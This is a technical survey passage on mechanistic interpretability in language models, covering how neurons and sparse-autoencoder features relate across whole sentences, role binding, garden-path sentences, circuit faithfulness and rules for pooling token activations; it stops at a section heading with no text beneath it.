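# Relationships between neurons across whole sentences in language models

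## What it means to relate neurons over a whole sentence

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word. The model computes each prediction through many layers of arithmetic, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what this arithmetic does. Most work in the field looks at something small, such as one neuron at one token. Researchers collect the tokens on which the neuron is most active and label it with a concept, for instance "legal clauses".

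The meaning of a sentence depends on more than the concepts in it. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. To capture the difference, researchers would have to describe how a model's units relate to one another across the whole sentence, and they have few settled methods for doing so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most methods for tracing a model's computation explain how it produces one specific token. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to isolate and summarise.

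### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where in the text it stands. This vector is the first state of the residual stream. Every token position has its own residual stream, and each layer reads the vector there and adds something to it. Writing h for the vector, and leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer performs two additions:

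h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers up to that point. Researchers use "activation" to mean either a layer's vector at one token or a single unit's value at that token.

Attention carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update the position of "chased" in "The dog chased the cat", a head takes the dot product of the query at "chased" with the key at each position it can access. It divides these scores by the square root of the vectors' dimension and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. If the weights are 0.1 on "The", 0.7 on "dog" and 0.2 on "chased" itself,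 the head mixes the value vectors in those proportions. It then multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "chased".

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. A neuron is one entry of the intermediate vector between the two multiplications. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) write in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that this vector typically has four times as many entries as the residual stream, and that a neuron counts as active when its value is positive.

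Attention and MLP layers depend on each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attention head that brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, where an MLP layer can then combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. A neuron has no direct access to other positions, so it can reflect information about an earlier word only if attention has already moved that information to the neuron's position.

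### One concept per unit

The usual way to describe a neuron is to run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and select the excerpts with the highest values. A person or a second language model then writes a short description of what the excerpts share. Feldhus and Kopf illustrate this with excerpts about childhood memories, an appreciation of science and a rewarding career, which the second model labels "Personal experiences or opinions".

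To test a label, researchers give it to another model along with new text and have that model predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and only about 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf point out that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the predicting model's skill with patterns more than the quality of the label.

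Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the unit fires, from sensitivity, the chance that the unit fires when the concept is present. Top excerpts are mainly evidence of specificity, so a researcher who sees that the "dog" unit is silent in a sentence can't conclude that the model has no representation of a dog.

Many neurons can't be described by a single label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together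 mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With 100 neurons, pairs alone would give 4,950 combinations. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. If "cat" and "chair" occur together, all three neurons are on, so the on/off pattern doesn't rule out "bread".

Superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training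 reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features.

Researchers still dispute how unreadable neurons really are, but many have moved to a different unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Its encoder takes an activation vector h and produces a list of numbers z, one per dictionary entry and most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

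‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Suppose h is (2, 2) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions, each at strength 2, rebuild h exactly, with an activity penalty of 4λ. The third alone, at strength 2.83, rebuilds h just as well with a penalty of only 2.83λ, so using the single entry gives a lower total. The directions normally have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

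Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and this report uses "unit" when a point applies to both neurons and features. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. The standard training objective treats each token's activation as an independent example, so it ignores which tokens belong to the same sentence.

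### Four ways for units to be related

The claim that two neurons are related in a sentence can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Two units co-activate when they are both active in the same span, which is any run of tokens that a researcher treats as one object, such as a sentence or a paragraph. Suppose an imaginary model has a dog feature and a cat feature. In "The dog chased the cat", the dog feature has the value 4 at "dog" and the cat feature has the value 5 at "cat", so they co-activate. They may be otherwise unrelated. If the cat feature stays at 5 when "goat" replaces "dog", it doesn't depend on that word. If it stays at 5 when a researcher sets the dog feature to zero, the dog feature doesn't influence it.

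Context dependence means that a unit's activation at one token depends on other tokens. A feature for financial institutions might have the value 6 at "bank" in "She paid the cheque in at the bank" and 0 at the same word in "She sat on the river bank". This relates a unit to the surrounding words but doesn't identify the other units through which those words affect it.

Influence means that a change in one unit causes a change in another unit or in the model's output. The basic test is ablation, in which a researcher sets a unit to zero, or to its average, and records what changes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) defines a feature's effect as the change in a chosen measure of the model's output when the feature's value becomes 0. Influence doesn't require co-activation. Suppose an active river feature pushes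 the finance feature to zero at "bank". The two would rarely be active in the same sentence, so a list of co-active pairs would miss the connection. Ablating the river feature would reveal it, because the finance feature would become active again.

In real models, features that are active together can support different interpretations of a sentence. Hanna and Mueller gave Pythia-70m, a small research model, ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". Here the bill may be what the politician signed, or it may be the subject of a clause still to come. Features for both readings were active on the same sentences, with more than half of each group active on average, even though one group makes a comma more likely as the next token and the other makes "was" more likely.

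Binding is the model's record of which item goes with which role or property. For sentences, *A model for structured information representation in neural networks* (2016) defines it as the assignment of words to variables such as agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one who undergoes the action). The imaginary dog and cat features are both active whichever animal does the chasing. If their values are still 4 and 5 after the nouns swap places, the pair contains no information about roles.

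### Same concepts, different roles

The problem with the dog and the cat is older than language models. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021) uses the same two animals to describe it in the human brain, and *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) gives the arithmetic behind it. If a system represents a sentence by adding up one vector per word, it loses the word order, because the sum is the same in any order. With (1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 0) for "chased" and (0, 0, 1) for "cat", both sentences add up to (1, 1, 1).

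One fix is to use a separate concept for each combination, such as "dog as agent" and "dog as patient". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that this takes an enormous number of concepts and fails to capture how they are related. Covering 50,000 words and 20 grammatical roles would take a million concepts, and in that list "dog as agent" would have no more in common with "dog as patient" than with "teapot as agent". They instead treat the representation as a set of pairs, each with a filler (the dog) and a role (the agent), so that the same filler can appear in different roles.

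A transformer does more than add up word vectors. Its activations at "cat" will differ between the two sentences, if only because "dog" and "chased" come before the word in one and only "The" comes before it in the other. Finding a difference therefore proves little. The open question is whether the difference records roles in the same way across sentences.

### A later word changes an earlier one

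The second case is "The old man the boat". Most readers take "the old man" as a person and get stuck at the second "the". In the correct reading, "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers towards the wrong structure.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that, in the language models discussed here, an attention head at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones. This makes it awkward to relate neurons over a whole sentence. In a square table of attention weights, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it, everything above the diagonal is zero. In "The old man the boat.", with the full stop as a sixth token, the row for "man" has three usable entries and the row for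 the full stop has all six. Adding layers doesn't let a position draw on later ones, since every layer has the same restriction.

"The old man sat down" begins with the same three tokens as "The old man the boat", so every activation at those tokens is the same too, in every layer. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) treats this as a basic weakness of representations that rely on early tokens. No neuron or feature at "man" can distinguish the verb from the noun. The activations there can at most leave both readings open, much as Pythia's did with the politician and the bill. Any revision has to happen at "the", "boat" or the full stop.

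So no token before the last can represent the whole sentence. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using the full stop to represent the sentence in models of this type, and Zhang and McCoy also use the full stop. BERT, an older model, doesn't have this limit because its attention runs in both directions. The full stop can access the whole sentence, but its activation serves to predict what comes next, and some of the information about the dog and the cat may stay at their own positions, where later tokens can fetch it through attention.

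One way around the restriction is to give the model the sentence twice, so that the second "man" comes after the first "boat". *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that the table of weights then has three non-zero blocks, one of which gives every token of the second copy access to every token of the first. However, the researcher is then studying how the model processes a repeated text rather than the original sentence.

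### What a sentence-level account has to predict

If a list of concepts were an adequate description of a sentence, adding a compatible adjective to a noun should add features and remove none, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by putting up to five adjectives before a noun and checking which features remained active at the noun. On synthetic data with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders matched the prediction. On real text, the set of active features changed in ways that didn't match human judgements of how much the meaning had changed. This is evidence against the list even for phrases where roles don't matter.

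An account of the whole sentence would have to do better there and also get the two example cases right. For the dog and the cat, it should predict which activations change when the nouns are swapped and which stay the same when the sentence becomes passive, since "The cat was chased by the dog" changes the word order but keeps the roles. It should also predict the result of an intervention. If some part of the activation represents the agent, then replacing the dog with the cat in that part should change the model's answer to "Who did the chasing?", and the same method should work on nouns that weren't used to find that part. For "The old man the boat", it should predict the same activations as for "The old man sat down" through the third token. From the fourth token on, it should predict a difference that concerns the role of "man" as well as the new word. None of these predictions follows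 from knowing that the concepts present are dog, chase and cat, or old, man and boat.

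## Choosing between neurons and learned features

An analyst who wants to relate units across a sentence first has to choose between neurons, which are already part of the model, and features, which require training a sparse autoencoder. Researchers started with neurons and mostly switched to features around 2023, but in 2026 several groups argued for returning to neurons.

### How learned features replaced neurons

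Early work on image models found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts. In 2020, *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, treated neurons as the building blocks of these models. One famous neuron didn't fit this view because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Anthropic first tried changing the model itself. *Softmax Linear Units*, a June 2022 paper listed on its Transformer Circuits Thread, used a different activation function to raise the share of neurons that seemed to match human concepts. Three months later, *Toy Models of Superposition* described artificial networks small enough for researchers to work out fully how polysemantic neurons arise. Superposition gave researchers a reason to search for combinations of neurons, which Bricken and colleagues did in 2023 with autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly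 and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *The Story So Far*, a history on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

Learned features also have problems. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activation exactly, so part of what the model computes ends up in an unlabeled error term. A larger dictionary may split one concept across several features. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, an animal feature might stay at zero on "dog" because the dog feature already covers that case. An analyst who counts how often the animal feature is active in the same sentence as a chasing feature would then miss the sentences about dogs. These problems were a reason to check how bad neurons really were, though they don't make neurons any better.

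### The same sentences in neurons and in features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they mostly compared learned features with the MLP's final output instead of the neurons themselves. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training. There is no comparable pressure to align them with single entries of the output.

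The team compared the options on subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". A second version replaces "athlete" with "athletes". The measure, m, is the difference between the model's logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) for the verb forms "does" and "do". A circuit is a small set of units that may be enough to produce this difference. The same neuron at "athlete" and at "like" counts as two members, so the circuit specifies where in the sentence each member acts.

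To test a circuit, the team ablated everything outside it, setting each of those units to its average over the dataset, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.6 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction measured with the circuit ablated and the rest intact. If the gap falls to 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

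There are far too many neurons to try every set, so the team estimated each neuron's contribution and kept those with the highest estimates. One method, Integrated Gradients, changes a neuron's value in steps between the two versions of a sentence and averages its effect on m, which took ten backward passes through the model. The other, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It makes the calculation linear by freezing parts of the nonlinear steps at their values for this input. Where two numbers are multiplied together, it halves the gradient through each to avoid double counting. A neuron's score is the difference in its value between the two sentences times its gradient, which is the change in m per unit of change in the neuron. For example, a neuron with a value of 3 for one sentence and 1 for the other, and a gradient of 0.4, gets a score of 0.8.

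On Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs per template and 40 for testing, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With Integrated Gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of features, but RelP removed this difference. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness (the abstract rounds this to the order of 100), a tiny fraction of the model's neurons, which number roughly 459,000 at every token position. The features came from existing dictionaries, and better dictionaries might do better, but results on two Gemma models showed the same pattern.

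For studying relationships, the result on edges, which are estimated influences of one neuron on another, may matter more. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. So a small set of neurons can be enough to reproduce the behaviour even when the list of influences among them is far too long for a person to read. RelP also freezes the attention weights, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which words a later attention head draws on. That is one of the main ways distant parts of a sentence could affect each other. The final ablations do include such effects because they used the original model.

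### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement depends on one property of one noun, but Arora and colleagues also tested a question that takes two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already traced this kind of question in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are trained stand-ins for the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether plain neurons would give a comparable attribution graph, a diagram of influences for one input.

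They wrote 50 such questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the highest-scoring neurons on each, which gave 257 for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these by hand whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

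This is good evidence that the chosen neurons do roughly what their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the diagram omits most of the 257 neurons and the team manually excluded 12 others. The question also contains only one city. A harder test for a sentence-level account would mention both Dallas and Miami and check whether the neurons link each city to its own state.

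### Modern neurons have two signs

Most current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron can also be active with a negative value. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied such neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Each neuron has two input vectors, a gate g and an "up" vector u, and one output vector w. With h for the rescaled residual stream at a token, its activation is

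SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

and the neuron adds this number times w to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g·h is 3, the gate's value is about 2.86. With u·h at 2 the activation is then 5.7, and with u·h at −2 it is −5.7. If g·h is −3, the gate's value is only −0.14, and the activation stays small unless u·h is very large.

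A strongly negative activation therefore also counts as activity, but it adds −w instead of w. Researchers call positive and negative activations a neuron's two poles. Measurements of which neurons are active in the same sentence should count the poles separately, because averaging over the sentence could cancel an activation of 5.7 at one word against −5.7 at another.

The three vectors also show roughly what a neuron does without running the model on any text. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares them across 12 models. Enrichment neurons, which add more of the direction they detect, dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend towards depletion neurons, which subtract it. In many neurons, g and u are almost at right angles. The paper explains this as double checking, where the neuron tests for two separate things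 before it responds strongly. This may help explain how neurons relate across a sentence, since multiplying two readings is one way to detect a combination.

### How many meanings does a neuron have?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata abandoned the view he had helped establish. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

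Cammarata argues that the odd mixtures are mostly generalisations that nobody had recognised. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to V shapes. In language models, a neuron may begin responding to related text during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Another neuron responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to unrelated things, until he noticed that the next word in many of those cases was "boat". The tool had analysed only the text before the neuron fired. The same mistake is easy to make with sentences, because a neuron's activation can reflect what the model is about to produce as well as the text it has already processed.

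The comparison that drew the most attention is with a 2023 labelling project by Bills and colleagues, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI. Even by its most generous measure, that project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in some ways, and points out that the 1.7% and the later 90% are not directly comparable.

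A fairer comparison keeps the model the same. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a looser standard for "one meaning". It is hard to tell how much comes from each. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

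Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports his other worry, which applies even if every neuron has one clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might play a quite different role when it fires together with one for socks, and a perfect list of single neurons would leave that out.

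### Descriptions that have to predict something

The companion study from Goodfire partly addresses the complaint about loose standards, because it requires a neuron's description to predict what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, first tested how many activations matter. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs on every run, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

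For a given strong activation, they then traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and called the result a subcircuit. Clustering a neuron's subcircuits gives its modes. Two passages belong to the same mode if the neuron's subcircuit contains the same other neurons in both, whether or not the passages look alike. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

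Tigges and colleagues have to know which other neurons a neuron works with before they can say what it means, so choosing between neurons and learned features is not an entirely separate first step.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast. For the Colorado neuron, passages about Utah would be harder to distinguish, and passages that mention Colorado without activating the neuron would be even harder.

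The simulation test is more demanding because the judge has to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers then replace the real values with these predictions. The score is the share of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron that the predictions repair. If 0.010 is restorable and the predictions restore 0.0073, the score is 73%, which is the figure the team reports for strong activations. They also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

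Together these results are better evidence than the audit percentages, though both come from the same company. Their weakness for studying sentences is that they focus on strong activations. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over all tokens, but grammatical roles might depend on many small activations that matter on only a few of those tokens, such as the verb after a long clause. A good first test would be to ablate the weak activations on Arora's agreement sentences and check whether the model still picks the right verb.

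### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most of the evidence so far concerns what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines the neuron's output instead. A neuron always adds the same output vector w, scaled by its activation, so one can study how the rest of the model uses that vector.

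They interpret the vector with the J-lens (Jacobian lens). As thezvi explains in *No Space Like J-Space*, the lens estimates how a change in the residual stream at each layer affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over a wide variety of contexts. When applied to a neuron's output vector, it shows which words the vector makes the model more likely to produce.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, and its automatic description doesn't mention John. But in both cases it contributes the name John, and it does this at its negative pole, where it adds −w.

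Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's two poles could still mean unrelated things, since only one pole is active at a time. The figure also doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single kind of text.

The J-lens may also miss things. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes experiments in which replacing "spider" with "ant" in the part of the activation that the lens captures changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. When the researchers suppressed that part, Claude could no longer do multi-step inference but still wrote fluently and classified sentences. So much of ordinary language processing seems to happen in parts of the activation that the lens doesn't capture. For example, the lens might miss a neuron that helps to mark "dog"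 as the agent, because the neuron might add nothing that corresponds to a word.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another to test whether an output means the same thing in different layers. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers, so the output vectors of neurons in distant layers can be compared directly. When they traced how the model recalls facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

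Neurons also need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. The same neurons remain after finetuning, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each one directly with its counterpart in the base model.

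### Could a neuron compute a relation?

All of these studies try to show that a neuron which seems to mix two concepts really has one meaning. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) instead treats the mixture itself as the neuron's meaning. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about their relationship, such as "fashionable", while "late" and "meeting" might produce "problematic".

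To look for such combinations, Claflin took a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features. He then trained a second network, a factorization machine, to predict what the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. One part of this network adds up features with fixed weights. The other part responds to pairs. In its standard form, with one number vᵢ per feature and fᵢ for the feature's activation, the pair term is

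½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²]

Suppose "late" has activation 2, "party" has activation 3, and both v's equal 1. The term is ½[25 − 13] = 6, the product of the two activations. If "party" is absent, the term is ½[4 − 4] = 0. The term is zero unless at least two features are active.

The combined system cut the reconstruction error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the additive part and only 4.5% from the pairs. When Claflin trained everything together, the error fell by 41%, and additive terms again accounted for most of the correction. These results are compatible with some real combinations, but much of the gain may come from concepts that a larger autoencoder would have found anyway.

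He also ran an experiment with text that was formal or informal and emotional or neutral. He chose one unit that was especially sensitive to the four conditions from the 7,500 in another autoencoder, trained on the factorization machine, and set it to different strengths. Its effect on the model's word scores depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027), while a comparison unit had no such effect. A result from one selected unit at that significance level is weak evidence. The unit also belongs to a trained add-on, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the model's own neurons work this way.

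A direct test would need sentences with neither word, with "late" only, with "party" only and with both. For a neuron's average activation a in each group, the quantity of interest is

interaction = a(both) − a(late only) − a(party only) + a(neither)

A neuron that simply stores two concepts might have averages of 6, 3, 3 and 0, which give an interaction of 0. A neuron that responds to their combination might have averages of 5, 0, 0 and 0, which give an interaction of 5.

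A large interaction wouldn't prove that a neuron detects how two words are related. Suppose a neuron adds 3 for each word and outputs only the part of the total above 4. It outputs 0 for either word alone and 2 for both, an interaction of 2, even though it only adds the words' contributions before applying the threshold. The researcher should therefore also calculate the interaction for the inputs to the nonlinear function. The test also needs sentences that contain both words without the relation, such as "The party chose its leader in late June". If the neuron fires as strongly there as in "She turned up late to the party", it detects the two words but not how they are related. If it does detect the relation, ablating it should make "fashionably" less likely in the sentences about turning up late to a party and have little effect on predictions in the other sentences.

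In Shone and Dunlap's description, a neuron's output vector is fixed, so the same pole can't add "fashionable" for a party and "problematic" for a meeting. That would take two poles or two neurons. A relation that applies to any pair of words, such as "the first noun is the agent of the verb", is even harder to fit into one neuron, because the vector the neuron adds can't vary with the noun.

### Matching the unit to the question

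The better choice depends on what the analyst wants to know and which tools already exist for the model. Neuronpedia (2026), a public library of interpretability data, hosts autoencoders for some open models, including a suite for Google's Gemma 3, which saves much of the work of learning features. For some questions, analyzing neurons takes almost no data. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used the weights of GPT-2 Small and a single sample text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to general properties of the surrounding text, including some that did not activate on the sample.

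The table gives a starting point for each kind of question. The entry on roles is an inference from how neurons and features work, since none of the studies above tested roles.

| Question about a sentence | Unit to start with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts occur together? | Features, if a good dictionary exists for the model | Training a dictionary where none exists; split or absorbed features hide some pairs |
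| What surrounding text does a unit depend on? | Neurons in the first layer; either unit in later layers | The weight-based shortcut comes from the first layer of one small model |
| Which units change the next word? | Neurons, with each pole counted separately | Hundreds of neurons per sentence to group and label, and far more edges |
| Do two concepts combine into a third? | Neurons, tested with all four combinations | New sentences and controls for every pair |
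| Who did what to whom? | The layer's whole activation vector, then neurons or features within it | No ready-made labels; needs sentences with the roles swapped |

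## Turning token activations into one description of a sentence

A neuron or feature has a separate value at every token. A 20-token sentence and a dictionary of 32,768 features give 655,360 values, nearly all of them zero. To find which neurons or features are active in the same sentence, an analyst usually starts by reducing each one's 20 values to one. Researchers call this pooling, and their choice of pooling rule can determine which neurons or features seem to matter.

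### Five pooling rules

Suppose a sentence has five tokens. Unit A has the values 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, which could happen if it is a feature for one particular word. Unit B could be a feature for formal style, and has the value 2 at every token.

| Rule | Unit A | Unit B | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 2 | What is active once the whole sentence is available | Units active only earlier |
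| Maximum | 9 | 2 | Brief, strong activations | How often the unit was active |
| Sum | 9 | 10 | Repeated weak activations | Comparability between short and long texts |
| Mean | 1.8 | 2 | The same, adjusted for length | Brief activations, especially in long texts |
| Share of tokens active | 20% | 100% | How widespread the activity is | How strong it is |

A has the larger maximum, 9 to 2, but B has the larger sum, 10 to 9. Without one of the tokens where A is zero, A would also have the larger sum, 9 to 8. Only B is active at the last token. Other small decisions can also change the ranking. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes a procedure that keeps only the N largest features at each token before summing. With N = 1, B is dropped at the third token, which reduces its sum to 8, below A's 9.

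Except for the last-token rule, all of these give the same result whatever order the values come in, as the sum of word vectors did in the example of the dog and the cat.

The best rule for combining token activations varies with the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. In document search, *Latent Terms* (2026) found that summing features worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum, probably because the maximum ignores repeated weaker activations. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) found that a few dictionary entries dominated the mean, and that an entry for numerical tokens had little influence on it. Averaging could therefore lose important information when a sentence is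 mainly about a number.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 19 pooling rules, 17 concepts and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each rule reduced a passage's activation vectors to one vector, from which a simple classifier had to detect the concept. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A hierarchical rule based on windows of text had the highest average score, 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. This difference is small, but the last token was also less consistent across models, and the gap was larger on six concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. The plain mean was also in the leading group.

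The concepts that no rule handled well may be more relevant to sentences. Classifiers stayed close to chance on causation and contrast, which concern how one part of a text relates to another, but scored above 0.9 on academic tone and bureaucratic style. Part of this difference comes from how Agarwal built the tests. The negative examples for causation and contrast were the same passages with the marker words removed or replaced, while those for tone and style came from different sources and may have differed in many other ways. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, so the ranking of rules may not hold for a 15-token sentence.

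### Pooling before or after the encoder

An analyst can encode each token's activation vector and pool the results, or pool the vectors first and encode once. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a unit applies a ReLU and its inputs at two tokens are −3 and 5. Encoding first gives 0 and 5, which average to 2.5. Averaging first gives an output of 1, because the −3 cancels part of the 5 instead of being set to zero. For a linear measurement, such as the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction, averaging before or after gives the same result.

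Many autoencoders replace the ReLU with a rule that keeps only the largest values. With such a rule, averaging the token activations before encoding can select features that encoding each token separately never selects. For example, an encoder might keep one feature out of three, with inputs of 5, 4 and 0 at the first token and 0, 4 and 5 at the second. Encoding each token separately selects the first feature and then the third. The averages are 2.5, 4 and 2.5, so encoding the average selects the second feature, which had the second-largest input at both tokens. A property that is moderately present throughout a sentence could behave like this second feature.

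Pooling first makes less sense for neurons, because the model never computes a neuron's response to an average of several tokens.

### What models store at punctuation

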